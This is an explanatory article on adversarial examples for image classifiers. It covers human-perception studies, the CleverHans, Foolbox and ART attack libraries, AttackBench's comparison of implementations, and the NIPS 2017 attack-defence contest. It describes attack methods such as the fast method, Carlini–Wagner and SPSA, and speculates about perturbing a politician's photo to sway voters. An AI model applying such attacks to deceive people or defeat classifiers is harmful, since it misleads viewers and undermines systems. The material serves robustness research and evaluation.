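| adv | A cat photo perturbed towards "dog" | 32 | Shows whether the attack causes errors |
| flip | The same cat photo with that perturbation upside down | 32 | Shows how many errors the damage alone causes |
| false | An aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" or "cat" | 40 | Shows whether the attack steers the answer |

Any visible noise can make a photo harder to recognise. The flip condition controls for this by turning the perturbation upside down, which preserves its size, colours and contrast but breaks its alignment with the photo. The two test networks classified at most 1.5% of these images as the target class.

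The control isn't perfect, because a perturbation computed for a particular cat may fall on its ears and eyes while the flipped copy falls on the carpet. The adversarial version could then simply hide more of the features people use to recognise the cat. The false condition avoids this problem because an aeroplane has no cat or dog features to hide, so a person who sees no trace of the target should choose it half the time.

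### A few more mistakes per hundred

In the false condition, people chose the target significantly more than half the time in all three groups. The effect was strongest for hazards and weakest for vegetables. It was clearest in fast answers and not significant in the slowest third.

In the other conditions, most people did worse on adversarial images than on either control:

| Group | People tested | Less accurate in adv than in image | Less accurate in adv than in flip |
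|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Hazards | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Vegetables | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The last column matters most. If the perturbation's alignment made no difference, about half the people would do worse in adv than in flip. A split of 22 to 13, as in the pets group, would occur by chance roughly one time in six. Across all three groups, 61 of 91 results were worse in adv, which is hard to attribute to chance, even though all 91 came from the same 38 people.

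Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), a team that included all seven researchers from the 2018 study, report the size of the effect in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Averaged over the groups, people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher for adversarial images than for flipped ones (95% confidence interval). The two test networks classified at most 17% of the adversarial images correctly, against 85% or more of the flipped ones. The word "influence" in the 2018 study's abstract describes the result for people better than "fool" in its title.

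Elsayed and colleagues looked through the images and noticed broken or strengthened edges, altered textures, and changes in dark areas, where a small difference in pixel value is easier to see. They did not run a controlled test of how the perturbations work.

### Was the cat still a cat?

If a perturbation makes a picture of a cat look convincingly like a dog, a person who answers "dog" has made no mistake. To rule this out, Elsayed and colleagues relied on the judgement of people with unlimited time.

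Their evidence on this point is thin. They single out one spider photo that people often mistook for a snake when they saw it briefly. The figure for long viewing comes from an email survey of 13 people about that photo. Otherwise, they invite readers to judge the published images for themselves.

Veerabadran and colleagues later ran a better test, in which 50 people classified the cats and dogs with no time limit. The participants misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the controls, so they still recognized the original animal in most of the adversarial images.

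But the 4.6-point gap is about as large as the low end of the range in the timed experiment, so the 2018 claim that the images do not fool people with unlimited time was too strong. The suggestion that the brain's feedback connections may protect people was also too strong, because it depended on the effect disappearing with time. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that part of the gap arose because the perturbations obscured parts of the animal. The comparison is loose, because the untimed experiment took place online with different people and covered only pets.

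### Guessing what the machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could work out a network's wrong answers. They collected images that others had published, told people that a machine had given surprising answers to them, and asked them to guess what those answers were. Many were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as an object. One was an orange-yellow blob that the network called a bagel.

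People guessed the network's labels better than chance in all eight experiments. When they had to choose from 48 labels, 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance, as did 90% when asked simply "What is this?"

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that these percentages are misleading. With 48 images and 48 labels, a random guesser matches the network once on average. Anyone with more than one match therefore counted as agreeing with the network, as did half of those with exactly one. By this measure, 45% of people guessing at random would agree with the network. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments matched it on as many as half of the images.

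They recalculated the results as the average share of images on which a person and the network agreed:

| Images | Options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, with a random second label | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, with the network's second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's answer | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 | 10.0% | 2.1% |
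| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photos with the small patches of Karmon's team | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects made by Athalye's team | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement is still above chance in every row, so the dispute is about its cause. Dujmović and colleagues think people mostly rule out labels that don't fit a colour or a shape. To test this, they showed people ten of the fooling images with four possible labels for each. When the alternatives were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, against a chance level of 25%. When every alternative shared an obvious feature with the image, the figure fell to 28.5%. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the network labelled a volcano were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The network had been more than 99% confident with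 all 1,000 labels available.

In another experiment, they made their own static-like images, and people did no better than chance. They also tried 20 images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. When the alternative labels were similar, people chose the networks' label less often than chance.

These experiments show that agreement depends heavily on the images and the options. They don't measure a typical level of agreement, because the researchers hand-picked difficult competing labels. Overall, people can often see why a network gave its answer, but the same features would rarely lead them to that answer alone.

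#### Looking like a dog and looking to be one

Zhou and Firestone themselves point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog. This is the most important distinction for this line of research, but neither a classifier nor a person in a forced-choice experiment can express it, because both have to pick a label. Someone who sees an aeroplane and has to press "cat" or "dog" may press "dog" because of a faint texture, while still knowing that it was an aeroplane.

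They doubted that people could see anything of the gibbon in the famous panda image, but thought this might have little to do with how people recognise objects. The change is so small that a monitor may not display it and the eye may not detect it. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the eye's limits can't be the main explanation, because networks also fail on changes that people see easily and ignore, such as a new colour or an unusual pose.

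### Tiny changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested whether people respond to image changes of the size that fools networks. They used ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16, without masks or a time limit. People saw two nearly identical versions of one photo, side by side, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Both versions showed the same subject, so the subject couldn't determine their choice.

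| Experiment | One version | The other version | Question | People | Choices above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat, made more cat-like to networks | The same cat, made less cat-like | Which is more like a cat? | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | Another subject, perturbed towards "cat" | The same photo with that perturbation mirrored | Which is more like a cat? | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | Another subject, perturbed towards "cat" | The same photo, perturbed towards "truck" | Which is more like a cat? Or a truck? | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

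The table uses cats as an example, and each experiment covered four classes or pairs of classes. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, averaged over the four perturbation sizes.

Each experiment has a weakness that another one avoids. In Experiment 2, the perturbation could have made a cat look more cat-like merely by sharpening the picture. In Experiment 3, people might have picked the more distorted version, although a separate check suggested that they didn't. Neither explanation works for Experiment 4, where people's choice between the same two pictures changed with the question. The weakness of Experiment 4 is that its question was odd, since people had to say which of two omelettes looked more like a cat.

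The effect was reliable even at ε = 2, but tiny. In Experiment 4, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, the same score someone would get by detecting the perturbation in one trial out of 25 and tossing a coin in the rest. A network that wasn't used to make the images scored 85.3%.

In a separate test, people classified single perturbed images and made few errors even at ε = 16. This is the best evidence that the small shift in choices didn't come from people misperceiving the images. They still saw an omelette, and the perturbation affected only a choice they couldn't make just by recognizing the omelette.

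The result undermines the idea that human eyes simply filter out such perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues believe that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. In a direct comparison at ε = 16, people preferred images from an attention-based network to those from a convolutional one, at a rate 10 to 13 points above an even split. The attention-based network's perturbations followed the edges in the photo more closely, and edges matter a great deal to human vision.

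### When most people change their answer

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much larger effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They computed their perturbations on adversarially trained networks, which they call "robustified". The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no mask, and chose among nine animal categories, so random guessing would be correct about 11% of the time.

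With the largest perturbations in the main comparison, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect, and neither did blending in a photo of the target animal to the same extent. Increasing the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

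These perturbations are limited to an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of all squared changes) of 30, for pixel values between 0 and 1, so their sizes aren't directly comparable with ε. Two unrelated ImageNet photos typically differ by about 130 on the same measure. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of the image, a norm of 30 would be a change of about 20 on the scale of 0 to 255, but the attack can concentrate much of the change in one part of the picture.

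An ordinary network relies partly on faint patterns that predict the class but mean little to people, and an attack can fool it by changing them. Adversarial training probably matters because it teaches the network to ignore these patterns. The attack then has to change larger structures, such as the outline of a head or the texture of fur, which people also rely on.

This also makes it uncertain whether the participants were wrong. Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as an error if it differs from the original photo's label. That rule was defensible in the 2018 experiment, because most people with time to look still gave the original label. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, nine out of ten answers changed, and looking for 800 milliseconds barely helped. If nearly everyone sees a bird in what used to be a photo of a dog, it is at least as natural to say that the picture now shows a bird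 as to say that they are wrong. The surprising finding is then how little an image has to change before people see something else in it, rather than that people make the same errors as machines.

### Monkeys, brain scans and the limits of robust networks

Researchers have also measured the brain's response to such images. Veerabadran and colleagues describe earlier work in which Yuan and colleagues fitted a network to face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to alter pictures towards a target category. Both monkeys' and people's judgements shifted as predicted, although the alterations were easy to see.

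In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues tried to control individual recording sites in the monkey inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway. On the first day they recorded responses to natural photos, typically at ten sites. Overnight they fitted a network to those responses and used it to design perturbations, which they tested on the second day. At one site that normally fired 54 to 294 times a second, the perturbed photos raised the average to 514. Activity at neighbouring sites changed much less. The changes to the photos were nearly invisible to the researchers.

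We can't tell what the monkeys saw from a strong response in a few neurons, and their only task was to keep their eyes on the screen. The team also computed a new perturbation for each photo instead of using one universal patch, because the model predicted that no single perturbation would work on every photo.

The human evidence at this level is less direct. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses existing brain scans to model areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Most of its perturbations had a size of ε = 5, which a pilot test indicated was too small for people to notice. The paper finds adversarially trained networks more brain-like than standard ones, but acknowledges that it is unknown how such targeted noise affects real brain responses.

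*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) studies differences between people by creating images that lie between two of a network's categories, such as frog and turtle, where viewers tend to disagree. Training a network on the group's answers improved its predictions by about 4%, and further training on one person's answers added about 2%. Based on these numbers, an attack tailored to a particular viewer would rely on only slightly better predictions than one aimed at everybody.

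Adversarially trained networks have succeeded in changing people's answers. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether such networks also see as people do. They took four of these networks and searched for images on which two of them confidently disagreed. One network might label an image a lion, for example, and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a total of 1,008 images.

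Each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four networks had to average about 50% because, on every image, one network chose "lion" and the other "race car", and people had to pick one of the two, so exactly one network matched each choice. A network with human-like vision would still have matched people's choices well over half the time, and none of them did.

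A more informative comparison used 17 other adversarially trained networks that had played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The images came from a search for ones on which such networks disagree, so agreement on ordinary photos is probably higher. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* also describes mixed evidence, with some studies linking robustness to more human-like behaviour and others finding that robust networks still make different errors from people.

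### Could someone doctor a politician's photo this way?

Elsayed and colleagues speculated that someone might affect an election by altering a photo of a politician to make the person look unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy, though they had tested only images of animals and vegetables. Five years later, Veerabadran and colleagues were more careful. They wrote that an attack might make a politician's photo look more like a cat or a dog, but left open whether it could change an impression such as trustworthiness. They were concerned about scale, because software could apply a weak effect to a very large number of pictures.

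The 52% result can't be converted into votes, although a small average effect can matter in a large population. The participants had to choose between two versions of a picture shown side by side, and the question directed their attention to the relevant difference. A voter normally sees one version, isn't asked such a question, and knows other things about the candidate. A proper test would need a network that predicts how trustworthy people find a face. Separate groups would then rate the original photo, the altered one, and a copy with the perturbation flipped.

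The perturbations from adversarially trained networks are strong enough to make the idea more plausible, and Gaziv and colleagues warn that malicious actors might use this knowledge to disrupt people's perception without their consent. But those perturbations changed most people's answers by adding recognisable features. A photo of a politician altered that much would be closer to an ordinary retouched picture than to an invisible attack.

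## Why did researchers need CleverHans, and what did it standardize?

Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the road-sign attacks they tested because no code was available. Missing or inconsistent attack code also makes defences hard to judge. If a classifier stays accurate under attack, it may be robust, or the researcher may have programmed the attack badly. Papernot and colleagues wrote CleverHans, an open-source library, so that everyone could run the same reference versions of the common attacks.

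Researchers can easily produce a weak attack by accident. Many programs store pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1, and attacks on handwritten digits often allow each value to change by up to 0.3. If a researcher keeps that setting for images stored on a scale of 0 to 255, each value can change by at most 0.3 of a brightness level. The attack then fails on nearly every image, and an ordinary network looks extremely robust.

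CleverHans let two teams run the same attack and report exactly what they had run. It could not guarantee that the attack was strong. Other researchers later found the same flaw in CleverHans and three rival libraries. Development had stopped by 2025.

### The horse, the founders and the releases

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions but had actually learned to read people's unconscious cues, and he failed when he could not see their faces. A model can likewise score very well on test data that resembles its training data without having learned the task. The CleverHans documentation for version 1.0.0 credits the name to a talk by Bob Sturm, who had used the horse as a metaphor for music-recognition software.

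Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel published the first CleverHans technical report in October 2016. Goodfellow was at OpenAI and Papernot and McDaniel were at Pennsylvania State University, so the library did not begin as a Google Brain project. Brain's share of the work grew when Goodfellow moved there and Nicholas Carlini, Alexey Kurakin, Tom Brown and other Brain researchers contributed code. The 2018 report has 25 authors, including students and company engineers. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 130 contributors and 2,476 changes to the code, about half of them by Goodfellow and Papernot.

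CleverHans's GitHub address changed with its maintainers. The description of the developers' mailing list, *cleverhans dev* on Google Groups, still points to OpenAI's account. By June 2018 the developers were publishing releases under the account of TensorFlow, Google's framework for building neural networks. The code now belongs to the CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
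|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | 2016 | TensorFlow only, with tutorials for two attacks |
| 2.1.0 | June 2018 | An attack that needs no gradients, and example code for adversarial patches and the NIPS contest |
| 3.0.0 | Late 2018 | Stronger attacks, a changed interface and partial support for PyTorch, another framework |
| 3.1.0 | By 2021 | Last version for the original TensorFlow and Python 2 |
| 4.0.0 | 2021 | Support for PyTorch, TensorFlow 2 and JAX |

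### Separating the model from the attack

The technical report describes CleverHans version 2.1.0. The library separates the classifier from the attack, so a researcher can replace either one without rewriting the other.

A class called Model defines the few things a classifier must provide, mainly a way to turn an input into the network's scores. The user wraps an existing network in this interface. Every attack belongs to a second class, Attack, and has a generate() method that takes clean inputs and settings such as ε and returns adversarial inputs.

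An attack can be an unfair test of a defence if the user leaves part of that defence outside the Model. For example, a defence might blur each image before classifying it. If the Model wraps only the network, the attack computes gradients for a system without the blur, and its perturbations may fail for that reason alone. In October 2018, a user asked on the Google Groups list how to handle preprocessing, and the advice was to put it inside the Model, since one Model can wrap another. The attack then computes gradients through the blur as well.

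The only defence in version 2.1.0 was adversarial training. The user passed an attack's output to the training function, which weighted clean and attacked images equally, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done.

### Eleven attacks

The eleven attacks fall into four groups according to how they search:

| Search | Attacks in version 2.1.0 |
|---|---|
| One step | Fast method |
| Many steps | BIM, PGD (BIM with a random start), the momentum iterative method, feature adversaries |
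| Search for a small change | L-BFGS, Carlini–Wagner, elastic net, DeepFool, the saliency-map attack |
| No gradients from the model | SPSA |

The momentum method bases each step partly on earlier gradients. The feature adversaries method alters an image so that its internal activations in the network resemble those of another image, instead of directly targeting a label.

The attacks in the first two groups take a limit such as ε and try to cause an error within it. Those in the third group try to cause the error with as little change as they can. L-BFGS is the slow search from 2013. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

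size(δ) + c·g(X + δ)

where g is a penalty that remains positive until the network makes the desired error. If c is too small, the search prefers a tiny perturbation that doesn't work. If c is too large, it finds a working perturbation that is bigger than necessary. The attack therefore runs several times to find a good value of c, which makes it far slower than the fast method. The saliency-map attack instead tries to change as few pixels as possible, and may change those by a large amount.

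SPSA estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, as Tsai and colleagues later did when they reprogrammed commercial services. It adds a small random pattern to the image, subtracts the same pattern from the original, compares the two losses, and averages many such comparisons. SPSA is useful for testing defences because it can still find which changes raise the loss when gradient masking misdirects the other ten attacks.

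A reference implementation can also settle what a published description means. The technical report's formula for the fast method omits the sign function. Anyone who programmed the formula as printed would move each pixel in proportion to its gradient, usually by far less than ε, and would get a much weaker attack.

### One evaluation from start to finish

To measure accuracy under the fast method with version 2.1.0, a researcher would write a program along these lines:

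```
model  = the trained network, wrapped in the Model interface
clean  = share of test images X that the model labels correctly

attack = FastGradientMethod(model)
X_adv  = attack.generate(X, eps=0.3, clip_min=0, clip_max=1)

robust = share of X_adv that the model labels correctly
```

Suppose the test set has 1,000 digits, and the network labels 990 correctly before the attack and 713 after it. Its clean accuracy is 99.0%, and its accuracy under this attack is 71.3%.

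To try a stronger attack, the researcher replaces FastGradientMethod with another class and chooses its settings. The result can change completely, as it did when Kurakin and colleagues tried a many-step attack on a network trained to resist one-step attacks. The technical report nevertheless states that high accuracy in a CleverHans benchmark corresponds to a robust model. That claim was too strong, because even a correct implementation of the fast method is a weak attack.

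### What to report, and when to change the version number

The developers asked researchers to report the version of CleverHans, the attack and all its settings. Their sample sentence gives the version, the fast method, ε = 0.3 and an accuracy of 71.3%. They also asked researchers to use an earlier paper's version when comparing results with it, and the latest release otherwise. CleverHans did not supply test data or prepare images, so researchers also had to describe their data and how they prepared it.

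Version numbers have three parts, as in 2.1.0. Under the usual convention, a bug fix raises the last number, a new feature raises the middle one, and a change that breaks users' existing programs raises the first. Papernot and colleagues also treat a fix as incompatible with the previous version if it changes the result of a benchmark, even if every old program still runs.

Suppose a team tests its defence with a faulty attack in CleverHans and reports 60% accuracy. The developers then repair the attack, and the repaired version would have cut that score to 45%. A second team tests a better defence with the repaired version and reports 50%. A reader who compares the papers would choose the worse defence. The developers therefore change the first number of the library's version, so that readers know the two scores come from different tests.

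In version 3.0.0, for example, many attacks became stronger, and users were advised not to compare results from any 2.x version with those from 3.x, according to release notes copied by Safety CLI, a software-security service. The notes also list changes to the programming interface as a reason for the new version number.

The next release, version 3.0.1, may have broken the rule. It fixed bugs in PGD's ε setting and in SPSA's early stopping. Either fix could plausibly change a benchmark score, but the developers raised only the last part of the version number. The release notes don't record whether any scores changed.

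### Foolbox, ART and later libraries

A rival library, *Foolbox* (2017), appeared within a year. It offered more than 15 attacks and worked with five frameworks, while CleverHans still worked only with TensorFlow. CleverHans evaluations typically fix ε and report accuracy, whereas Foolbox searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image and averages the sizes.

Accuracy at a fixed ε and Foolbox's average smallest change can rank models differently. Suppose the smallest changes that make model A misclassify three test images are 2, 9 and 10, and for model B they are 5, 5 and 5. At ε = 8, A gets two of the three right and B gets none. At ε = 4, B gets all three right and A gets two. Foolbox's average is 7 for A and 5 for B. Averaging avoids having to choose one ε, but a few very resistant images can raise the result.

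Foolbox's developers presented it as an improvement on CleverHans. One of them, Jonas Rauber, also co-wrote the 2018 CleverHans report. According to release notes collected by PyUp, Foolbox's third version was a complete rewrite for speed.

IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has a wider scope. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes it as a collection of attacks and defences, with defences that include adversarial training and methods that remove noise from images. ART also includes poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data; extraction attacks, which copy a model by querying it; and inference attacks, which reveal information about a model's training data.

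| Library | Frameworks | Attacks | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans 4 | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, JAX | Adversarial examples | Reference code for benchmarks |
| Foolbox 3 | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | Adversarial examples, including attacks that see only the model's decisions | Finding the smallest perturbation |
| ART | Several, including PyTorch and TensorFlow | Adversarial examples, poisoning, extraction, inference | Testing and defending whole systems |
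| Torchattacks | PyTorch | Adversarial examples | Simple use by PyTorch developers |
| AdvLib | PyTorch | Adversarial examples | Efficient attacks, with a separate ε for each image |

More specialised tools followed. *BlackboxBench* (2023) compares black-box attacks, both those that query the model and those that rely on transfer, and lets users build new attacks from parts of existing ones. It lists AdvBox, which covers attacks on hosted services and face recognition, and RealSafe, which also tests object detectors.

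### Does the same attack work equally well in every library?

With several libraries offering attacks of the same name, researchers could again get different results from what they thought was one method. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) measured these differences. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the inventors' own code, against nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image.

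For each attack they plotted the network's accuracy against the size of the perturbation and measured the area under the curve. A strong attack makes accuracy fall early, which leaves a small area. They also built a "best attack" by taking, for each image, the smallest successful perturbation that any implementation had found. The score, which they call optimality, is

(A_none − A_attack) ÷ (A_none − A_best)

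where A_none is the area if accuracy never fell. With areas of 9 for no attack, 3 for the best attack and 5 for the one being tested, the score is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. They then averaged each attack's scores over the networks.

CleverHans and four other libraries gave similar results for the fast method, with a score of about 63% on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ limit. The score is low because a one-step attack is weak, and the agreement between libraries suggests that simple attacks are easy to standardise.

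APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, varied much more. Besides the L2 and L∞ norms, the table uses L1, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

| Images | Measure of size | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | Original code, 90.9% | ART, 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | Original code and AdvLib, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| ImageNet | L2 | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% |
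| ImageNet | L∞ | AdvLib, 97.0% | Original code, 39.1% |

Cinà and colleagues traced ART's low L1 score mainly to a default setting. ART starts the attack from five random points and the original code from one, so ART uses up its 2,000 passes sooner. The extra starts are not a programming error, and they could help a user without that limit. The L1 row may also compare two slightly different methods, because the results list the stronger implementation as a variant designed for L1 and ART's as plain APGD. The L∞ row doesn't have that problem, and the gap there is still 20 points.

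On ImageNet, the original code did far worse than AdvLib's. The team noticed that the two versions maximise different loss functions by default. A researcher who runs the original code can therefore still get a weak test. Some implementations didn't run properly. For example, the DeepFool attack in Torchattacks failed on certain class labels.

AdvLib and Foolbox often ranked among the best performers in AttackBench, while CleverHans, ART and DeepRobust, another PyTorch library, did not do so consistently. AdvLib's developers, Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed, are both on the AttackBench team, and team members also invented two of the top-ranked attacks. Others therefore have a reason to repeat the comparison, which they can do with the published code. The low scores also came from default settings under one limit, and a careful user could improve some of them.

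### A flaw in four libraries

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), by several of the same researchers, had already reported a flaw in the PGD code of four popular libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks. The code returned the image from the last step, even if an earlier one had been better. Comparing the libraries would not have revealed the flaw, because they all shared it.

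Suppose an attack takes 40 steps. The image fools the network at step 25, but later steps overshoot, and by step 40 the network classifies it correctly again. The program returns the image from step 40, so the researcher records a failure, even though a program that saved the best image so far would have returned a successful one. This flaw matters most for attacks that jump back and forth instead of settling, so its effect probably varies a great deal between models.

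If two teams use the same faulty code, their scores remain roughly comparable, but both models can look more robust than they are. *Indicators of Attack Failure* calls for retesting all defences evaluated with the affected code. AttackBench avoids the flaw by recording the best image each attack finds, whatever the library returns, so someone who uses the library directly may get weaker results than AttackBench's scores suggest.

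In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 follow-up, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues advise researchers to check library code before relying on it, especially for safety-critical systems or to satisfy regulators. They note that the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. A company could pass a test of those requirements because its attack code was weak, without intending to mislead anyone.

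### Is CleverHans still maintained?

For practical purposes, CleverHans is no longer maintained, although its front page still describes it as "under continual development". An April 2026 copy of its Ecosyste.ms entry, with statistics collected six to nine months earlier, shows no code changes in the preceding year. The last update had come almost two years before, and 45 reported issues remained open. The latest release was still version 4.0.0, from 2021, and the developers list Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.7, both long out of date, as the versions they test with.

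Some people still use CleverHans. The main Python package site recorded 1,707 downloads in a month, and 188 more users starred the project on GitHub during the year it went unchanged. Its total of 6,354 stars is a poor guide to current use, since few people remove a star when they switch to another tool.

No single library has replaced CleverHans. Researchers can run individual attacks with Foolbox, ART, Torchattacks or AdvLib, and use AttackBench to check which library's version of an attack is strongest. To compare defended image classifiers, many use AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks, and RobustBench, a public ranking based on it.

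## What did the NIPS 2017 contest between attacks and defences measure?

A shared library such as CleverHans makes attacks easier to repeat, but the inventor of a defence usually still chooses which attacks to test it against. In 2017 Google Brain ran a contest in which independent teams wrote attacks and defences without seeing each other's programs. The contest measured how well each defence did, on average, against attacks that were not designed for it. The best defence classified 95.3% of adversarial images correctly on average, but only 11.8% against the single attack most effective against it.

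### Independent attackers and secret images

A test of a new attack can mislead too, because the researcher may have rebuilt someone else's defence badly. Kurakin and colleagues, who organised the contest, wanted both attackers and defenders to have a reason to win. They considered a contest like this less conclusive than a mathematical proof but much closer to real conditions than a defender's own tests.

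The contest had three tracks, for non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Attackers submitted programs that alter any image to fool an unknown classifier, and defenders submitted classifiers. In the targeted track, the organisers chose the target class for each image.

Teams had from July to 1 October 2017 to prepare their entries, with three optional practice rounds. The organisers gave them 1,000 images for development and kept another 5,000 secret for the final round. The images fitted ImageNet's classes but were new, so nobody could have trained on them. The organisers labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand.

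The contest images were easier to classify than ordinary ImageNet photographs. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) say in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that this was intentional. Their network correctly classified 97.9% of the clean contest images in the first practice round, compared with 79.8% of ImageNet's validation images. A contest score of 95% is therefore not comparable with an ImageNet score.

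The organisers split the images into batches of 100 and, for each batch, set the largest allowed pixel change, ε, at random to 4, 8, 12 or 16. An attack program received the images and ε, and had 500 seconds per batch. The organisers then cut any larger pixel change back to ε. Attackers could not query the defences, so they had to rely on transfer or guess which networks the defenders would use.

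### Counting the points

A defence earned a point for each attacked image it classified correctly:

defence score = correct answers ÷ (number of attacks × number of images)

An attack earned a point for each error it caused, or, in the targeted track, each time a defence gave the target class:

attack score = successes ÷ (number of defences × number of images)

Attacks that crashed or ran out of time on any image did not count towards the defences' scores, and defences that failed in the same way did not count towards the attacks' scores. The published scores imply that 145 of the 156 attacks and 105 of the 107 defences counted. The 145 attacks make 145 × 5,000 = 725,000 trials. TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, earned 691,044 points in the defence track, which is 95.3% of the number of trials.

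| Track | Entries | Winner's score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted attack | 91 | 78.2% | 34.6% (fast method) |
| Targeted attack | 65 | 40.2% | 20.0% (BIM towards the target, 20 steps) |
| Defence | 107 | 95.3% | 77.3% (ensemble adversarial training) |

TSAIL won all three tracks. The baselines were programs that the organisers supplied for comparison.

### The average and the worst case

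After the contest the organisers also calculated a worst-case score for each defence, which is its accuracy against the single attack that hurt it most:

| Rank | Team | Average score | Worst-case score | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% | 51 |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% | 126 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% | 97 |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% | 87 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% | 129 |
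| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% | 17 |
| 56 | Best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% | 17 |

One attack can defeat a defence almost completely and still barely lower its average score over 145 attacks. TSAIL's classifier made 33,956 errors in total, 4,408 of them caused by a single attack. Without that attack, the team's average would have risen only to 95.9%. A real attacker would pick the attack that works, so the worst-case score measures security better.

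Even the worst-case score probably overstates how well a defence would withstand an attacker who knew how it worked and always used the largest ε. Nobody in the contest could compute an attack on a rival's complete defence, and each score mixes images with ε = 4 and images with ε = 16.

Kurakin and colleagues conclude that practical systems may be able to become reasonably robust against black-box attacks. The average scores support this, but every defence in the top five scored below 30% against at least one attack whose author had not seen the defence.

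The attacks also did much worse against some defences than they did on average. TSAIL's non-targeted attack fooled the defence that resisted it best on only 13.6% of images. The runner-up, Sangxia Huang's, had almost the same average (77.7%) but still succeeded on 34.1% of images in its worst case. For every targeted attack, there was at least one defence against which it never produced the target class.

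### Where the defence baseline came from

The best baseline was based on Brain's earlier work on adversarial training for ImageNet, which had made a network resist one-step attacks but not iterative ones. In that work, Kurakin and colleagues had noticed that a network trained on adversarial images from the fast method classified such images more accurately than clean ones. The fast method uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and the resulting pattern is so regular that a network can learn to infer the label from it. The researchers called this label leaking and avoided it by training on a one-step attack towards the least likely class, which does not use the true label.

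They also tried training on iterative attacks, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They had found that iterative attacks transfer poorly between networks, which suggested that resistance to one-step attacks might be enough against a black-box attacker.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that it wasn't. They tested the same adversarially trained Inception v3 with three one-step attacks at ε = 16:

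| How the attacker computed the perturbation | Top-1 error rate |
|---|---|
| On the network itself | 26.6% |
| On an ordinary Inception v4 | 36.3% |
| On the network itself, after a small random step | 64.8% |

An attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who uses a different network. Here the one who knew the network did worse, which is a sign of gradient masking. Close to each image, the network's loss curves so sharply that the gradient poorly predicts the loss farther away. A random step moves the attacker out of that small region, and the gradient becomes useful again.

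This can happen in standard adversarial training because the network's own weights determine the attacks it trains on, so training can reduce the loss by weakening those attacks without making the network more robust. Ensemble adversarial training takes some of the attacks from other networks, whose weights stay fixed. The network that became the contest baseline, an Inception ResNet v2, trained on attacks against itself in some batches and against an ordinary Inception v3 or Inception ResNet v2 in others.

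Tramèr and colleagues then tried 20 attacks made on networks that had played no part in the training, and recorded the highest error rate that any of them caused:

| Training of Inception ResNet v2 | Error on clean images | Highest error under transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Adversarial | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 27.0% |

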